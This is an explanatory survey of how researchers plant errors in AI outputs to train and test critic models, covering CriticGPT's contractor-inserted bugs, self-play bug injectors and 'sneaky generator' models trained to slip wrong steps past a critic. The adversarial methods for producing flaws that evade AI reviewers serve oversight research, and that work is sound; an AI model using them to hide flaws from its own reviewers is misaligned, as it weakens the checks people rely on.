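# Measuring how closely planted errors match the errors models make

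## Planted errors, natural errors and what it means for them to match

A critic is a model or a person that reads an AI system's output, such as a program, a summary or a scientific paper, and reports its flaws. AI companies train their models partly on people's ratings of answers, so a rater who overlooks a mistake rewards it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic that OpenAI trained to help such raters find bugs in ChatGPT's code. Other critics review research papers or check software changes before they go into use.

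Training or testing a critic requires answers with known flaws, and a common way to get them is to add the flaws. A *planted error* is a flaw that a person, a rule or a model has put into an answer on purpose, and whichever of these added it is the *injector*. Many papers use the terms synthetic, injected or inserted error instead. A *natural error* is a flaw that a person or model made while trying to do the task. For a critic of AI output, the natural errors that matter are those made by models, but many studies compare planted errors with people's mistakes, which code repositories and retraction notices already record.

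### Why researchers plant errors

Researchers who plant errors in a paper know what those errors are, so they can compute a critic's *catch rate*, the share of known errors it reports. They can't do this for an untouched paper because nobody has a full list of its errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to measure how many AI reviewers would find, because human reviews vary too much in quality to serve as the standard. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30.

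The answer key is imperfect, though. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. The key also omits any errors that were in the document before the planting. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) plants five errors in each of 30 documents and counts a critic's correct report of a pre-existing flaw as a false positive. Planted errors are therefore much better for measuring misses than for measuring false alarms.

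Planting also lets researchers control the number, type and severity of errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses four error types at three levels of severity. Each of the twelve combinations appears once per paper, spread over three copies so that no copy contains an implausible number of mistakes. In training, planting can provide a nearly endless supply of errors. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) pairs an agent that plants bugs with an agent that repairs them, and penalises the planting agent for bugs with very high or very low repair rates. This method trains an agent to repair bugs, not to critique work, but difficulty could be tuned in the same way when training a critic.

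Planted errors are useful only if they resemble the errors the critic will meet later. Testing on unrepresentative errors gives the wrong score and may favour the wrong critic. Training on them could do more harm, because the critic can learn to look for the injector's usual errors and any traces it leaves in the text, and gets no practice on mistakes the injector never makes. Litvak, who spread the 100 errors evenly across categories, warns that the errors AI reviewers miss may be the most common and most important ones in real papers.

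### One error of each kind

McAleese and colleagues print a natural error by ChatGPT. The task was to open a file but refuse anything outside the folder `/safedir`. Shortened, the check in ChatGPT's answer was this:

```python
path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
```

The path `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` also starts with `/safedir`, so the check lets it through. The code runs and looks finished, but it compares the text of the paths when it should compare the locations they point to.

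For a planted error, take a correct function that averages a list, and let an injector change the divisor:

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / (len(xs) - 1)   # was: len(xs)
```

The injector can record the line, the old text and the new text, and one edit reverses the error. The ChatGPT error has no correct original version. Natural errors in model-written code are also often omissions. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports on a study of three older code models in which the most common bug was misreading the task, followed by missing corner cases and references to objects that do not exist. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) analysed 86,726 faulty code samples from seven models and found that generated code often omits basic checks on its input. This suggests that a model's own faulty `average` would more plausibly divide by the right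 number but crash on an empty list.

### Errors in between

Some errors fall between planted and natural. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the evidence does not support, by how their errors arose. Natural benchmarks collect model outputs from the intended task and look for errors afterwards. Semi-natural benchmarks also contain genuine model errors, but their makers set up conditions that make errors likely. For example, PsiloQA withholds the context that a question requires, and HaluEval-Wild picks real user queries that tend to trigger failures. Synthetic benchmarks create the error or the misleading evidence directly, as FAVA-Bench does by inserting false facts into text.

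Semi-natural errors are real mistakes, but the setup used to elicit them affects which kinds occur. A model without its context will mostly invent things, so a benchmark built that way overstates how common invention is. Belikova and Rykov warn that errors in synthetic benchmarks may reflect the procedure that made them, and that a good score on these benchmarks may not transfer to natural failures.

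Code has semi-natural errors too. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told a coding agent to add a feature to an existing program without breaking anything, and kept the attempts that made an existing test fail. For comparison, they also told the agent to plant bugs.

### P, Q and the distance between them

Each error can be written as a triple (*x*, *y*, *f*) of a task, an answer and a flaw in that answer. Natural errors follow a probability distribution P over these triples, and planted errors follow a distribution Q. If *h*(*x*, *y*, *f*) is the chance that a critic reports the flaw, the critic's catch rate is the average of *h* under P for natural errors and under Q for planted ones. Belikova and Rykov similarly treat benchmarks as distributions over inputs, outputs, evidence and labels, and a detector's score as an average over the distribution.

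P depends on both the model and the range of tasks, so an injector that matched last year's model may not match this year's.

A simple measure of how far apart P and Q are is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. For error types with natural shares *p*₁, *p*₂, … and planted shares *q*₁, *q*₂, …, it is

TV = ½ (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + …).

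It equals 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. With three invented types:

| Error type | Natural | Planted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread task | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Missing corner case | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Wrong operator | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

The differences add up to 0.80, so the distance is 0.40. To match the natural mix, the injector would have to change the type of 40% of its errors.

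When TV(P, Q) is measured over full triples, no critic's catch rates on planted and natural errors can differ by more than that distance. A distance of 0.05 would mean a gap of at most five percentage points for every possible critic. In practice nobody can estimate the distance over full triples, because two real programs almost never coincide. Researchers compare something coarser, such as error types. Sorting errors into types can hide differences but never add any, so a large distance between type frequencies proves that P and Q differ, but a small one doesn't show how different the errors within each type are.

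### Four questions about a match

If P and Q were identical, planted errors would be a perfect stand-in. Short of that, studies ask one or more of four narrower questions:

- Are the same types of error equally frequent in both sets?
- Can a person or a trained classifier tell which set an error came from?
- Are the errors equally hard to catch, and equally severe, meaning that they do the same harm to the usefulness or correctness of the answer?
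- Do critics get the same scores, and the same ranking, on both sets?

A yes to one of these does not carry over to the others. Suppose a natural and a planted set contain exactly the same mix of types, and two critics have these catch rates:

| | Natural errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 70% | 50% |
| Critic B | 50% | 70% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

The type frequencies match and the sets are equally hard when averaged over the two critics, but the ranking is reversed. A company that chose its critic using the planted set would pick B, which does worse on natural errors. If the injector also left a stray blank line beside every flaw, a classifier could separate the sets perfectly, yet critics that ignore blank lines would score exactly as before. A ranking can also stay the same even when the scores differ. For example, if one critic catches 40% of natural errors and 90%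 of planted ones, and another catches 20% and 70%, the first critic ranks higher on both sets.

In real data, too, bugs can match in one respect and differ in others. Sonwane and colleagues found that the accidental bugs from feature-adding had a mix of types close to that of bugs from real repositories, which were mostly developers' mistakes. But the code changes that introduced the accidental bugs averaged 4,376 tokens (word fragments), compared with 353 in a collection built by reverting developers' commits. Length alone would therefore often reveal the source, although about half of the added lines were documentation. The accidental bugs were also harder to repair, with Claude Sonnet 4 fixing 41% of them and 64% of the bugs from reverted commits. Repairing a bug is a different task from noticing one, but the gap is a reason to doubt that matching the types of bugs also matches their difficulty.

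In a study of peer review, *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in AI conference papers. Human raters who read a sample of 50 thought that only 8% sounded obviously machine-written, but that 34% didn't fit the sentences around them. The best review system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that undermined a paper's main claim. On withdrawn papers, which contained errors their human authors had made, the same system found 26% of the errors even under a lenient matching rule, and every other system also did worse than on the planted set. The withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, so part of the drop may be due to the subject rather than the kind of error.

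Planted errors are good enough for choosing between two critics if the critic that does better on them also does better on natural errors. To estimate how many natural errors a critic will miss, its catch rate must also carry over from planted errors to natural ones.

### The selection problem

All four comparisons need a *natural reference set*, a collection of natural errors to hold the planted ones against. An error enters such a collection only after someone has found it, and people find some kinds of error far more often than others. If type *i* makes up a true share *pᵢ* of all errors and finders detect a fraction *dᵢ* of that type, its share in the reference set is

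*rᵢ* = *pᵢdᵢ* / (*p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + …).

Suppose half of a model's errors are easy to find and half are hard, and finders detect 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Out of 100 errors, they find 40 easy and 10 hard, so the reference set is 80% easy, compared with 50% of the model's real errors. An injector that copies this set has a distance of 0 from the reference and 0.30 from the model's real errors. A critic that catches 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones would score 78% on the planted set and 60% on the model's real errors.

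Code review provides evidence for this effect. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of bugs from software repositories. Human reviewers noticed the first set before the change went into the main code, while the second set slipped through and developers fixed it later. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people noticed early and 64.2% of those that escaped. All ten models compared did better on the bugs noticed early, by about 15 to 23 percentage points. The two sets were filtered differently, so whether people noticed the bugs may not explain the whole gap, but a reference set made up only of bugs that reviewers caught would have made these models look better. The bugs that OpenAI's team compared with bugs inserted by contractors have the same limitation, since a person had already caught each of them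 in ChatGPT's answers.

The mix of bug types in a collection also depends on who searches for them. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over 18 months in 20 repositories, then had AI agents search the same code as it stood at the start of that period. No agent found more than 21% of the maintainers' bugs. Most of the agents' other findings were real, since a panel of model judges confirmed 84% of those that matched no maintainer fix. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons make up 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes and 18.5% of the agents' findings, while a missing branch for a supported kind of input makes up 18.0% of the fixes and 7.7% of the findings. Even within a single type, repeated runs of one agent typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' list. An injector tuned to one collection would therefore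 be wrong for the other, even though both come from the same code. Maintainers also choose which bugs to fix, so for their list *dᵢ* has to cover the chance that someone finds a bug and thinks it worth repairing.

If the detection rates were known, we could undo the distortion by dividing each observed share by its detection rate. In the example, 0.8 divided by 0.8 and 0.2 divided by 0.2 give equal amounts again. Litvak proposes a correction of this kind. If reviewers catch only 10% of some type of error, it assumes that there are ten times as many as they caught. Litvak also expects it to fail for now, because some types may escape every reviewer. Seven of the 100 planted errors did, all of them deletions of text that should have been there, and multiplying a count of zero still gives zero. The correction also takes its detection rates from planted errors, so it works only if planted errors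 of a given type are as hard to catch as natural errors of that type, which is one of the things the comparison is meant to test.

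## CriticGPT: bugs inserted by contractors and bugs found in ChatGPT's answers

In 2024 McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code. They compared planted errors, which were bugs that paid contractors added to ChatGPT's answers, with natural errors, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes that raters had caught. The comparison covered difficulty, severity and critics' scores.

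### How the contractors planted bugs

The team started from answers that ChatGPT had given in OpenAI's training process. It kept those in which at least half of the lines were Python and cut each one down to its largest block of code. A contractor then had four things to do:

1. Edit the code to add one or more subtle bugs.
2. Explain each bug in writing, as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
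3. Check that an AI critic misses each bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. Rate four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one assembled from the contractor's own explanations.

The team did not strictly enforce the check against the critic, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the researchers and AI critics. The team also replaced the critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

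Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a specific bug to look for. The team used the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how people will rate a critique, and then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scores highly. The team held back some of the altered answers as a test set called Human Inserted Bugs.

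A second test set, Human Detected Bugs, came from routine ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It consists of programming tasks where the original rater gave the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. The team also selected for cases where the rater described the bug well. Good descriptions make it easier to judge whether a critique mentions the bug, but selecting for them probably favours bugs that are simple to explain.

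### Harder to find and more severe

To measure difficulty, the team had contractors review answers from both sets without AI help. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. Other contractors then judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each review had missed any clear and severe problem. Reviews that missed none counted as comprehensive. A larger share of reviews were comprehensive for the detected bugs, so people found those easier. Severity ratings, also from 1 to 7, were higher for the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues chart both results without printing the values.

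Some of the extra difficulty measured for tampered answers may come from the number of bugs rather than how well the contractors hid them. A tampered answer can contain ChatGPT's own mistakes as well as the contractor's, and a comprehensive review has to find all the serious ones. The severity chart covers comprehensive reviews, so it probably leaves out the bugs that reviewers missed.

The check against the critic would make planted bugs harder to catch even if the contractors' first ideas were natural. A bug passes the check if the critic misses it at least once in three runs. If the critic catches a bug with probability *h* on each run, the bug passes with probability 1 − *h*³. A bug caught 90% of the time passes only 27% of the time, while one caught 30% of the time passes 97% of the time. If the contractors' first ideas are split evenly between these two kinds, the critic catches 60%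 of them on average. Among the bugs that pass, 78% are of the harder kind, and the average catch rate is 43%.

The detected bugs were filtered in the opposite direction, toward easier bugs, because a rater had to notice each one. These two filters would make even two samples from the same pool of ChatGPT errors differ in difficulty. The comparison therefore shows that planted bugs are harder than the natural bugs people notice, and it probably overstates how much harder they are than ChatGPT's mistakes in general.

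Selecting for difficulty can also change the types of error, since the bugs that pass are the ones a particular critic tends to miss. Asking for subtle bugs can have a similar effect even without a critic. When Sonwane and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to plant bugs, they asked for ones that nobody could reliably find by reading the code, and suggested using shared data and hidden side effects. Most of the resulting bugs involved inconsistent stored state or data that two parts of a program shared by mistake. The bugs that the same model made by accident while adding features were spread much more evenly across the types.

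### Classifiers that look for tampering

To check whether the inserted bugs had a trivial giveaway, McAleese and colleagues also trained *discriminators*, language models that estimate whether code is good or has a planted bug. They added a large amount of other good and bad code to the training data to make the discriminators as accurate as possible. On a test with equal numbers of tampered and untampered answers, small models struggled to do better than chance, and accuracy rose smoothly with the computing power used in pretraining.

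The small models' failure to distinguish code with a planted bug from unaltered code is evidence against crude traces of editing, such as odd formatting, but it is not good evidence that the bugs are realistic. Even if contractors reproduced ChatGPT's errors perfectly, a strong discriminator could identify the altered code by finding the bug, so high accuracy wouldn't show that the bugs were unrealistic. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the bugs may just be hard to see. A test of realism would have to measure how well a classifier distinguishes planted bugs from ChatGPT's own.

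Such a test would also need to match the tasks. In CriticGPT's training data, tampered answers averaged 396 tokens and unmodified answers 313. Their questions were also longer, averaging 110 tokens compared with 92, even though the contractors edited only the answers. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart could therefore gain some accuracy from length alone. Comparing each tampered answer with its own original would remove the difference in questions.

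The team also wanted to use the gap between discriminators and critics to measure how much critics fail to report. They reasoned that if a model can tell that an answer is bad, a good critic built on that model should be able to point out why. But on the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Critics can therefore catch planted bugs that fool a classifier, so discriminator accuracy can't replace a measured catch rate.

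### The same critics on both sets

The team scored critics on inserted bugs mainly by the share of their critiques that mentioned the planted bug, and compared them on detected bugs by the share that were comprehensive. The difference between the two scores is meaningless, but how the critics rank on each set is informative.

The team compared five systems. Two were ordinary ChatGPT and a version of ChatGPT with less training, which was a fairer match for CriticGPT. The third was CriticGPT straight after reinforcement learning, which the paper calls "RL only". The last two were CriticGPT and ChatGPT with an added search procedure. This procedure generates 28 partial or complete critiques per answer and picks one using the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage of code the critique comments on.

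The systems ranked in much the same order on inserted and detected bugs. All the other systems beat the less-trained ChatGPT on both sets, and adding search generally helped on both. The exception was the order of RL-only CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT. RL-only CriticGPT missed inserted bugs substantially less often than ChatGPT, but its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's on detected bugs. A comparison using only inserted bugs could therefore favour the system that does worse on detected ones.

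McAleese and colleagues give several reasons for this. In training, CriticGPT learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It also became more cautious in general, making fewer false claims but missing more errors, and it was trained with less compute than ChatGPT. Only the first reason is a direct effect of planting the wrong mix of errors, and the comparison can't separate its effect from the others. Using different scores for the two sets may also explain some of the reversal.

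Raters' preferences between critiques changed less. On inserted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On detected bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. The models' smaller lead over people on detected bugs fits the finding that people do better on those bugs.

People can prefer a critique that doesn't catch more bugs, though. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, attributes the preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's on natural bugs partly to fewer invented problems and trivial complaints. RL-only CriticGPT left out more doubtful claims than ChatGPT did, which could also make it less comprehensive.

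The team also trained versions of CriticGPT without any tampered answers, using only ratings of critiques of unmodified code. In tests where GPT-4 replaced the human raters, these versions did much worse on inserted bugs and also on detected ones. So training on planted bugs made a critic better at finding natural bugs, even though the two kinds differed. Raters agreed less when they had no known bug to look for, and the researchers suspect that this caused the gap by making the reward model worse. If they are right, the gain came from raters knowing which bug to look for, not from any resemblance between planted and natural bugs. Testing the value of resemblance would require training two critics on equally well-described bugs, one on planted bugs and the other on natural ones.

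McAleese and colleagues conclude that the distribution of inserted bugs is "quite different" from that of natural model errors, and they list this as a key limitation. OpenAI adds that the project focused on errors a critic can point out in one place, while real mistakes can be spread across an answer.

### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

Another experiment gives an idea of how many natural errors are missing from a set like Human Detected Bugs. The team had RL-only CriticGPT critique a large number of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When a critique named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that there was a problem and that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low scores to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

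However, the 6% applies to answers rated flawless in general, while the 24% applies only to those in which CriticGPT had named a problem. If it had named one in half of the answers, the 24% would amount to 12% of the total, not counting problems it missed. Contractors may also have accepted some problems that CriticGPT invented, as OpenAI says trainers sometimes do. Most of the answers were not code, so neither percentage measures how many coding bugs the raters overlooked.

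Hidden tests can find natural bugs without relying on a person to notice them. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short Python functions and kept the 110 faulty solutions that passed the tests the model could see but failed a hidden set. A critic from another company flagged 10.7% of the faulty solutions in one reading. When it read each solution eight times, it flagged 30.0% of the faulty solutions at least once, but also 16.0% of correct ones.

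Dong's set is selective in a different way, as it excludes any bug that the visible tests exposed. Some of its bugs may also be impossible to recognise from the task description. Critics from three model families all missed the same 57 of the 110 faulty solutions, and two model raters judged that for 44 of those 57 the task description did not specify what the hidden tests required. A set like this can include bugs that raters would overlook, but someone has to remove the cases in which the test is stricter than the instructions.

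OpenAI's later code reviewer, described by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, can search a whole repository and run programs. They say CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. They tested the new reviewer on problems that an earlier reviewing model had found and people had verified, and they acknowledge that this test can't credit correct findings outside that list. The reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in code written by people than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With less computing time per review, its performance also fell faster on Codex's code. This suggests that testing a critic on human mistakes could make it look better than it is on model mistakes, even when neither kind was planted.

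### Matching on catch rate and severity

If planted errors are too hard and too severe, one remedy is to give them unequal weight. A team first has the same panel of reviewers examine both sets. It then sorts the errors into cells by how often the panel catches them and how severe the panel thinks they are. Each planted error gets a weight equal to the natural share of its cell divided by the planted share. Here is an example with invented numbers:

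| Cell | Natural share | Planted share | Weight | New critic's catch rate on planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, mild | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 90% |
| Easy, severe | 20% | 15% | 1.33 | 90% |
| Hard, mild | 25% | 25% | 1.0 | 40% |
| Hard, severe | 15% | 50% | 0.3 | 50% |

The new critic catches 57.5% of the planted errors. When each category is weighted by its share of natural errors, the score is 0.40 × 90% + 0.20 × 90% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.15 × 50% = 71.5%. The unweighted figure is too low as a forecast for natural errors because half of the planted errors are both hard and severe, compared with 15% of the natural ones.

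The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the planted set has 200 errors, only 20 of them are easy and mild, and these now determine 40% of the result. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 93 equally weighted errors. The team could instead stratify by drawing a smaller sample of the planted errors that matches the natural shares. The 20 easy, mild errors would then have to make up 40% of the sample, so it could contain at most 50 errors. Planting more easy, mild errors would be better than either method, and it is the only solution if the injector has produced none, because there would be no such errors to weight or sample.

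The 71.5% is a good forecast only if the critic does equally well on planted and natural errors within each cell. Suppose that in the cell for hard, mild errors, the planted ones are mostly wrong operators, the natural ones are mostly missing checks, and the panel finds both equally hard. If the new critic catches only 10% of the missing checks, its true catch rate on natural errors is 64%. Also grouping by error type would help, but each extra property divides the same errors into smaller groups. Weighting also doesn't correct for traces of editing or for natural errors that the reference set lacks.

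Difficulty also depends on the model being tested. Sonwane and colleagues found that GPT-5 repaired 68.7% of bugs from developers' reverted commits and 67.8% of those that Claude had planted on purpose, so the two sets were about equally hard for it. GPT-4o repaired 32.8% of the first set and 13.4% of the second. Planted errors that match natural ones in difficulty for one critic may therefore be much too hard for another.

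The panel should not include the critic under test. If a team sorted errors by that critic's own hits and misses, the weighted planted score would automatically equal the natural score. But the team would need the natural score to calculate the weights, so it would learn nothing new from the planted set.

### Models that learn to plant errors

McAleese and colleagues suggested another way to close the gap: training models to insert subtle errors of the kinds that models naturally make. Several teams have since trained models to insert errors, but with other goals. Most teams reward the model for errors that are valid, hard to repair or hard to detect, and then measure whether a second model improves by training on them.

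Training a model to insert bugs has an advantage over simply asking for them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* found that a plain request led to superficial one-line changes. Its trained injector receives a reward of 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the share of attempts in which the repairing agent succeeds, provided *s* is neither 0 nor 1. A bug that the agent repairs one time in ten earns 0.82, and one that it repairs half the time earns 0.10. The reward is −0.8 for a valid bug that the agent always or never repairs, and −1 for an invalid bug.

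The same team admits that its injector's main method, deleting pieces of code, produces bugs that are less natural than those in public repositories. The team therefore also reuses the agent's failed repairs as new bugs. These are closer to natural errors because the agent made them while trying to write working code, although the program already had a planted bug. Training on the full mixture raised the agent's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems reported by people. The gain shows that the practice was useful, but practice can help even if the bugs don't resemble real ones.

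Aiming for a particular difficulty can make errors less varied. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write bugs that another model would repair in one or two of three attempts. To save time, they based the reward on a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the repair rate from the bug-writing model's internal activity. The share of its output in the target range rose from 9.8% to 19.6%. In wider experiments that included mathematics and short coding puzzles, training against a single probe made the generated tasks converge on one topic. The team reduced the problem by using several probes and counting only the lowest score. An injector trained to match the catch rate of natural errors could similarly learn to repeat one type of error that has the right difficulty.

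In *SWE-growth* (2026), an agent practises on an injected bug only if the original program runs, the edit obeys the rules, and the chosen tests fail afterwards while other designated tests still pass. None of these checks compares the bug with natural ones. *ATGen* (2025) trains a model to write software tests using faulty programs sampled from a model, out of concern that planted bugs would teach it to detect artificial flaws.

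*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the contest between contractor and critic. One model, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step in a mathematical solution as a wrong one, and a critic judges whether the step is correct. The generator wins if the critic accepts the wrong step. To check that the error is real, another model continues the solution several times from both the original step and the altered one. The altered step is kept only if the model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This rule selects for severe errors even more strictly than the CriticGPT contractors did, because it excludes any mistake that the model sometimes notices and corrects later.

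Two rounds of training raised the share of the sneaky generator's valid errors that fooled the initial critic from 20.6% to 30.3%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) sets up a similar contest, in which a generator learns to produce errors that deceive a model that scores reasoning steps. When this scoring model was used to guide problem-solving, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest comparable one. This measures error detection only indirectly, because accuracy can rise without the scoring model catching more errors.

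Chen and colleagues tested their critic more directly, on steps from real model solutions that people had labelled correct or wrong. Its average accuracy over the two kinds of step rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on the ProcessBench benchmark. On DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models, the average rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but only because accuracy on correct steps rose from 45.9% to 68.2%. The share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. Like RL-only CriticGPT, it had learned from planted errors to raise fewer false alarms, and it missed more of the natural errors.

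## Summaries, citations and Java exceptions: comparing error types and measurable features

Comparing how often each type of error occurs among planted and natural errors can reveal gaps like those in CriticGPT's training data before anyone trains a critic.

### Counting types, step by step

A comparison of type frequencies has five steps:

1. Choose a *taxonomy*, a list of error types with definitions and examples, before looking at the data.
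2. Mix the planted and natural errors, hide which is which, and have at least two people label each one.
3. Check that the labellers agree. The usual measure is *kappa*, which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.
4. Compare the shares of each type. The total variation distance gives the size of the difference, and a chi-square test gives the probability of a difference at least that large if both sources had the same mix.
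5. List the types that appear on only one side.

Suppose a team labels 200 errors in summaries from each source. The counts are invented:

| Error type | Natural | Planted |
|---|---|---|
| Information from outside the source | 60 | 56 |
| Wrong name or number | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong relation or event | 60 | 24 |
| Wrong time or place | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong link between statements | 10 | 0 |

The differences add up to 100 errors out of 200, so the distance is 0.25. For samples of equal size, the chi-square statistic is the sum of (difference)² / (combined count) over the types. Wrong names contribute 50² / 130 = 19.2, and the total is 44.8. With five types, identical mixes would give a value above 9.5 only 5% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. This check is necessary because even two samples of 200 from the same mix would typically be about 0.07 apart.

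The injector planted no wrong links, but it could still plant them at a low rate. If 1.5% of its errors were wrong links, a sample of 200 errors would have about a 5% chance of containing none.

Labelling mistakes make the planted errors and the models' errors look more alike. If the labellers pick the right type 80% of the time and otherwise choose one of the other four at random, every observed share moves toward 20%. On average, the distance falls to 0.19 and the chi-square statistic to about 23. The labellers would also put about 10 planted errors under "wrong link", which would hide the fact that the injector made none.

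Random mistakes like these can only make the difference between planted and natural errors look smaller, provided they affect both equally, so the labelling should be blind. If a team keeps the type the injector was told to plant and has people label only the natural errors, the mistakes differ between the two groups and can make them look different when they aren't.

A coarse taxonomy can hide a difference even when the labels are perfect. If the team merges the last four types into "misreports the source", the natural errors split 60 to 140 and the planted ones 56 to 144. The distance drops to 0.02 because the surplus of wrong names offsets the shortage of wrong relations and links.

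### Planted errors and summarizers in 2021

Summaries suit this method because anyone can check them against the source. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, defined seven types of factual error. Their examples use an article about the US drug regulator, the FDA, approving the first Ebola vaccine in 2019:

| Type | Example of an error in the summary |
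|---|---|
| Relation | The FDA rejected the vaccine |
| Entity | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Circumstance | The approval came in 2014 |
| Coreference | "They" refers to the wrong people or to nobody |
| Discourse link | Two steps in making the vaccine are in the wrong order |
| Out of article | China has begun clinical trials of another vaccine |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything |

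Three crowdworkers labelled each sentence of 2,250 model-written summaries. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.58 on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 0.39 on the type of error, even for sentences that all three considered wrong. About 1% of errors fitted none of the seven types.

The mix of errors varied a lot with the task. On CNN/Daily Mail, a set of news articles with summaries of about three sentences, entity and coreference errors were the most common. On XSum, out-of-article and entity errors were the most common. Each XSum summary is a single sentence, so errors that span several sentences couldn't occur.

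In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared errors planted by two injectors with errors made by real summarizers. One injector edited a correct summary by rule, for example by swapping a name, number or pronoun or adding "not". The other had a model paraphrase a correct summary and used its tenth-best attempt, on the assumption that any new information in it was probably false. The natural errors came from XSum summaries by BART, a leading model at the time, and from CNN/Daily Mail summaries by ten models.

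Their taxonomy sorts errors into those about entities, events, other noun phrases and anything else. It splits each of the first three into errors that muddle the article's content and errors that add something new. On XSum, 60% of BART's errors added something new. The CNN/Daily Mail models rarely added anything new and mostly got events wrong when they shortened or merged sentences. Neither injector reproduced these patterns. The rule-based one muddled events almost only by swapping pronouns.

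The two authors labelled the errors themselves. On 50 summaries that both labelled, they agreed 74% of the time on which words were wrong, and when they marked the same words, they agreed on the type of error 84% of the time. Random labelling mistakes at that rate would make a mismatch between planted and model errors look smaller, so they couldn't explain one.

Goyal and Durrett also trained detectors on the planted errors. The detectors were over 90% accurate on new planted examples, but 64% to 77% accurate on real CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 51% to 54% on XSum, where guessing would give 50%. Training on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the errors raised the best accuracy on XSum to 78.7%. However, natural errors from one dataset can be worse training data for another than planted errors are. Detectors trained on the natural XSum errors reached at most 55.9% on CNN/Daily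 Mail, while the best detector trained on rule-planted errors reached 76.7%.

### Error types in newer models

The models in both studies are now obsolete, and the mix of errors has changed. *HALoGEN* (2025) applied categories like FRANK's to summaries by more capable models and found that grammatical errors had become rare, while wrong entities and relations were common. Of the 17 errors that added outside information, 11 came from one small model, OLMo 7B. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an injector copying BART's errors on XSum would add outside information too often to match the errors of stronger models.

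Newer models also make errors that older taxonomies don't cover. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined how tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions about documents. The researchers started with a published taxonomy but developed new types specific to journalism because some hallucinations fell under "miscellaneous". A list of error types missing from the planted errors is only as complete as the taxonomy used to make it, and an injector built from that taxonomy will miss the same errors.

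*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) relies on such a list. It plants six of the seven FRANK types, leaving out grammar, and cites the 2021 finding that the taxonomy covers about 99% of errors. For each document, the injector writes one false version with each of nine strategies. Two strategies produce coreference errors and one adds outside information, so before any filtering these types make up 22% and 11% of the planted errors. These shares reflect the number of strategies, not how often models make each mistake. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) instead first examines which sections of a bug report models tend to misreport, then uses the results to plant errors.

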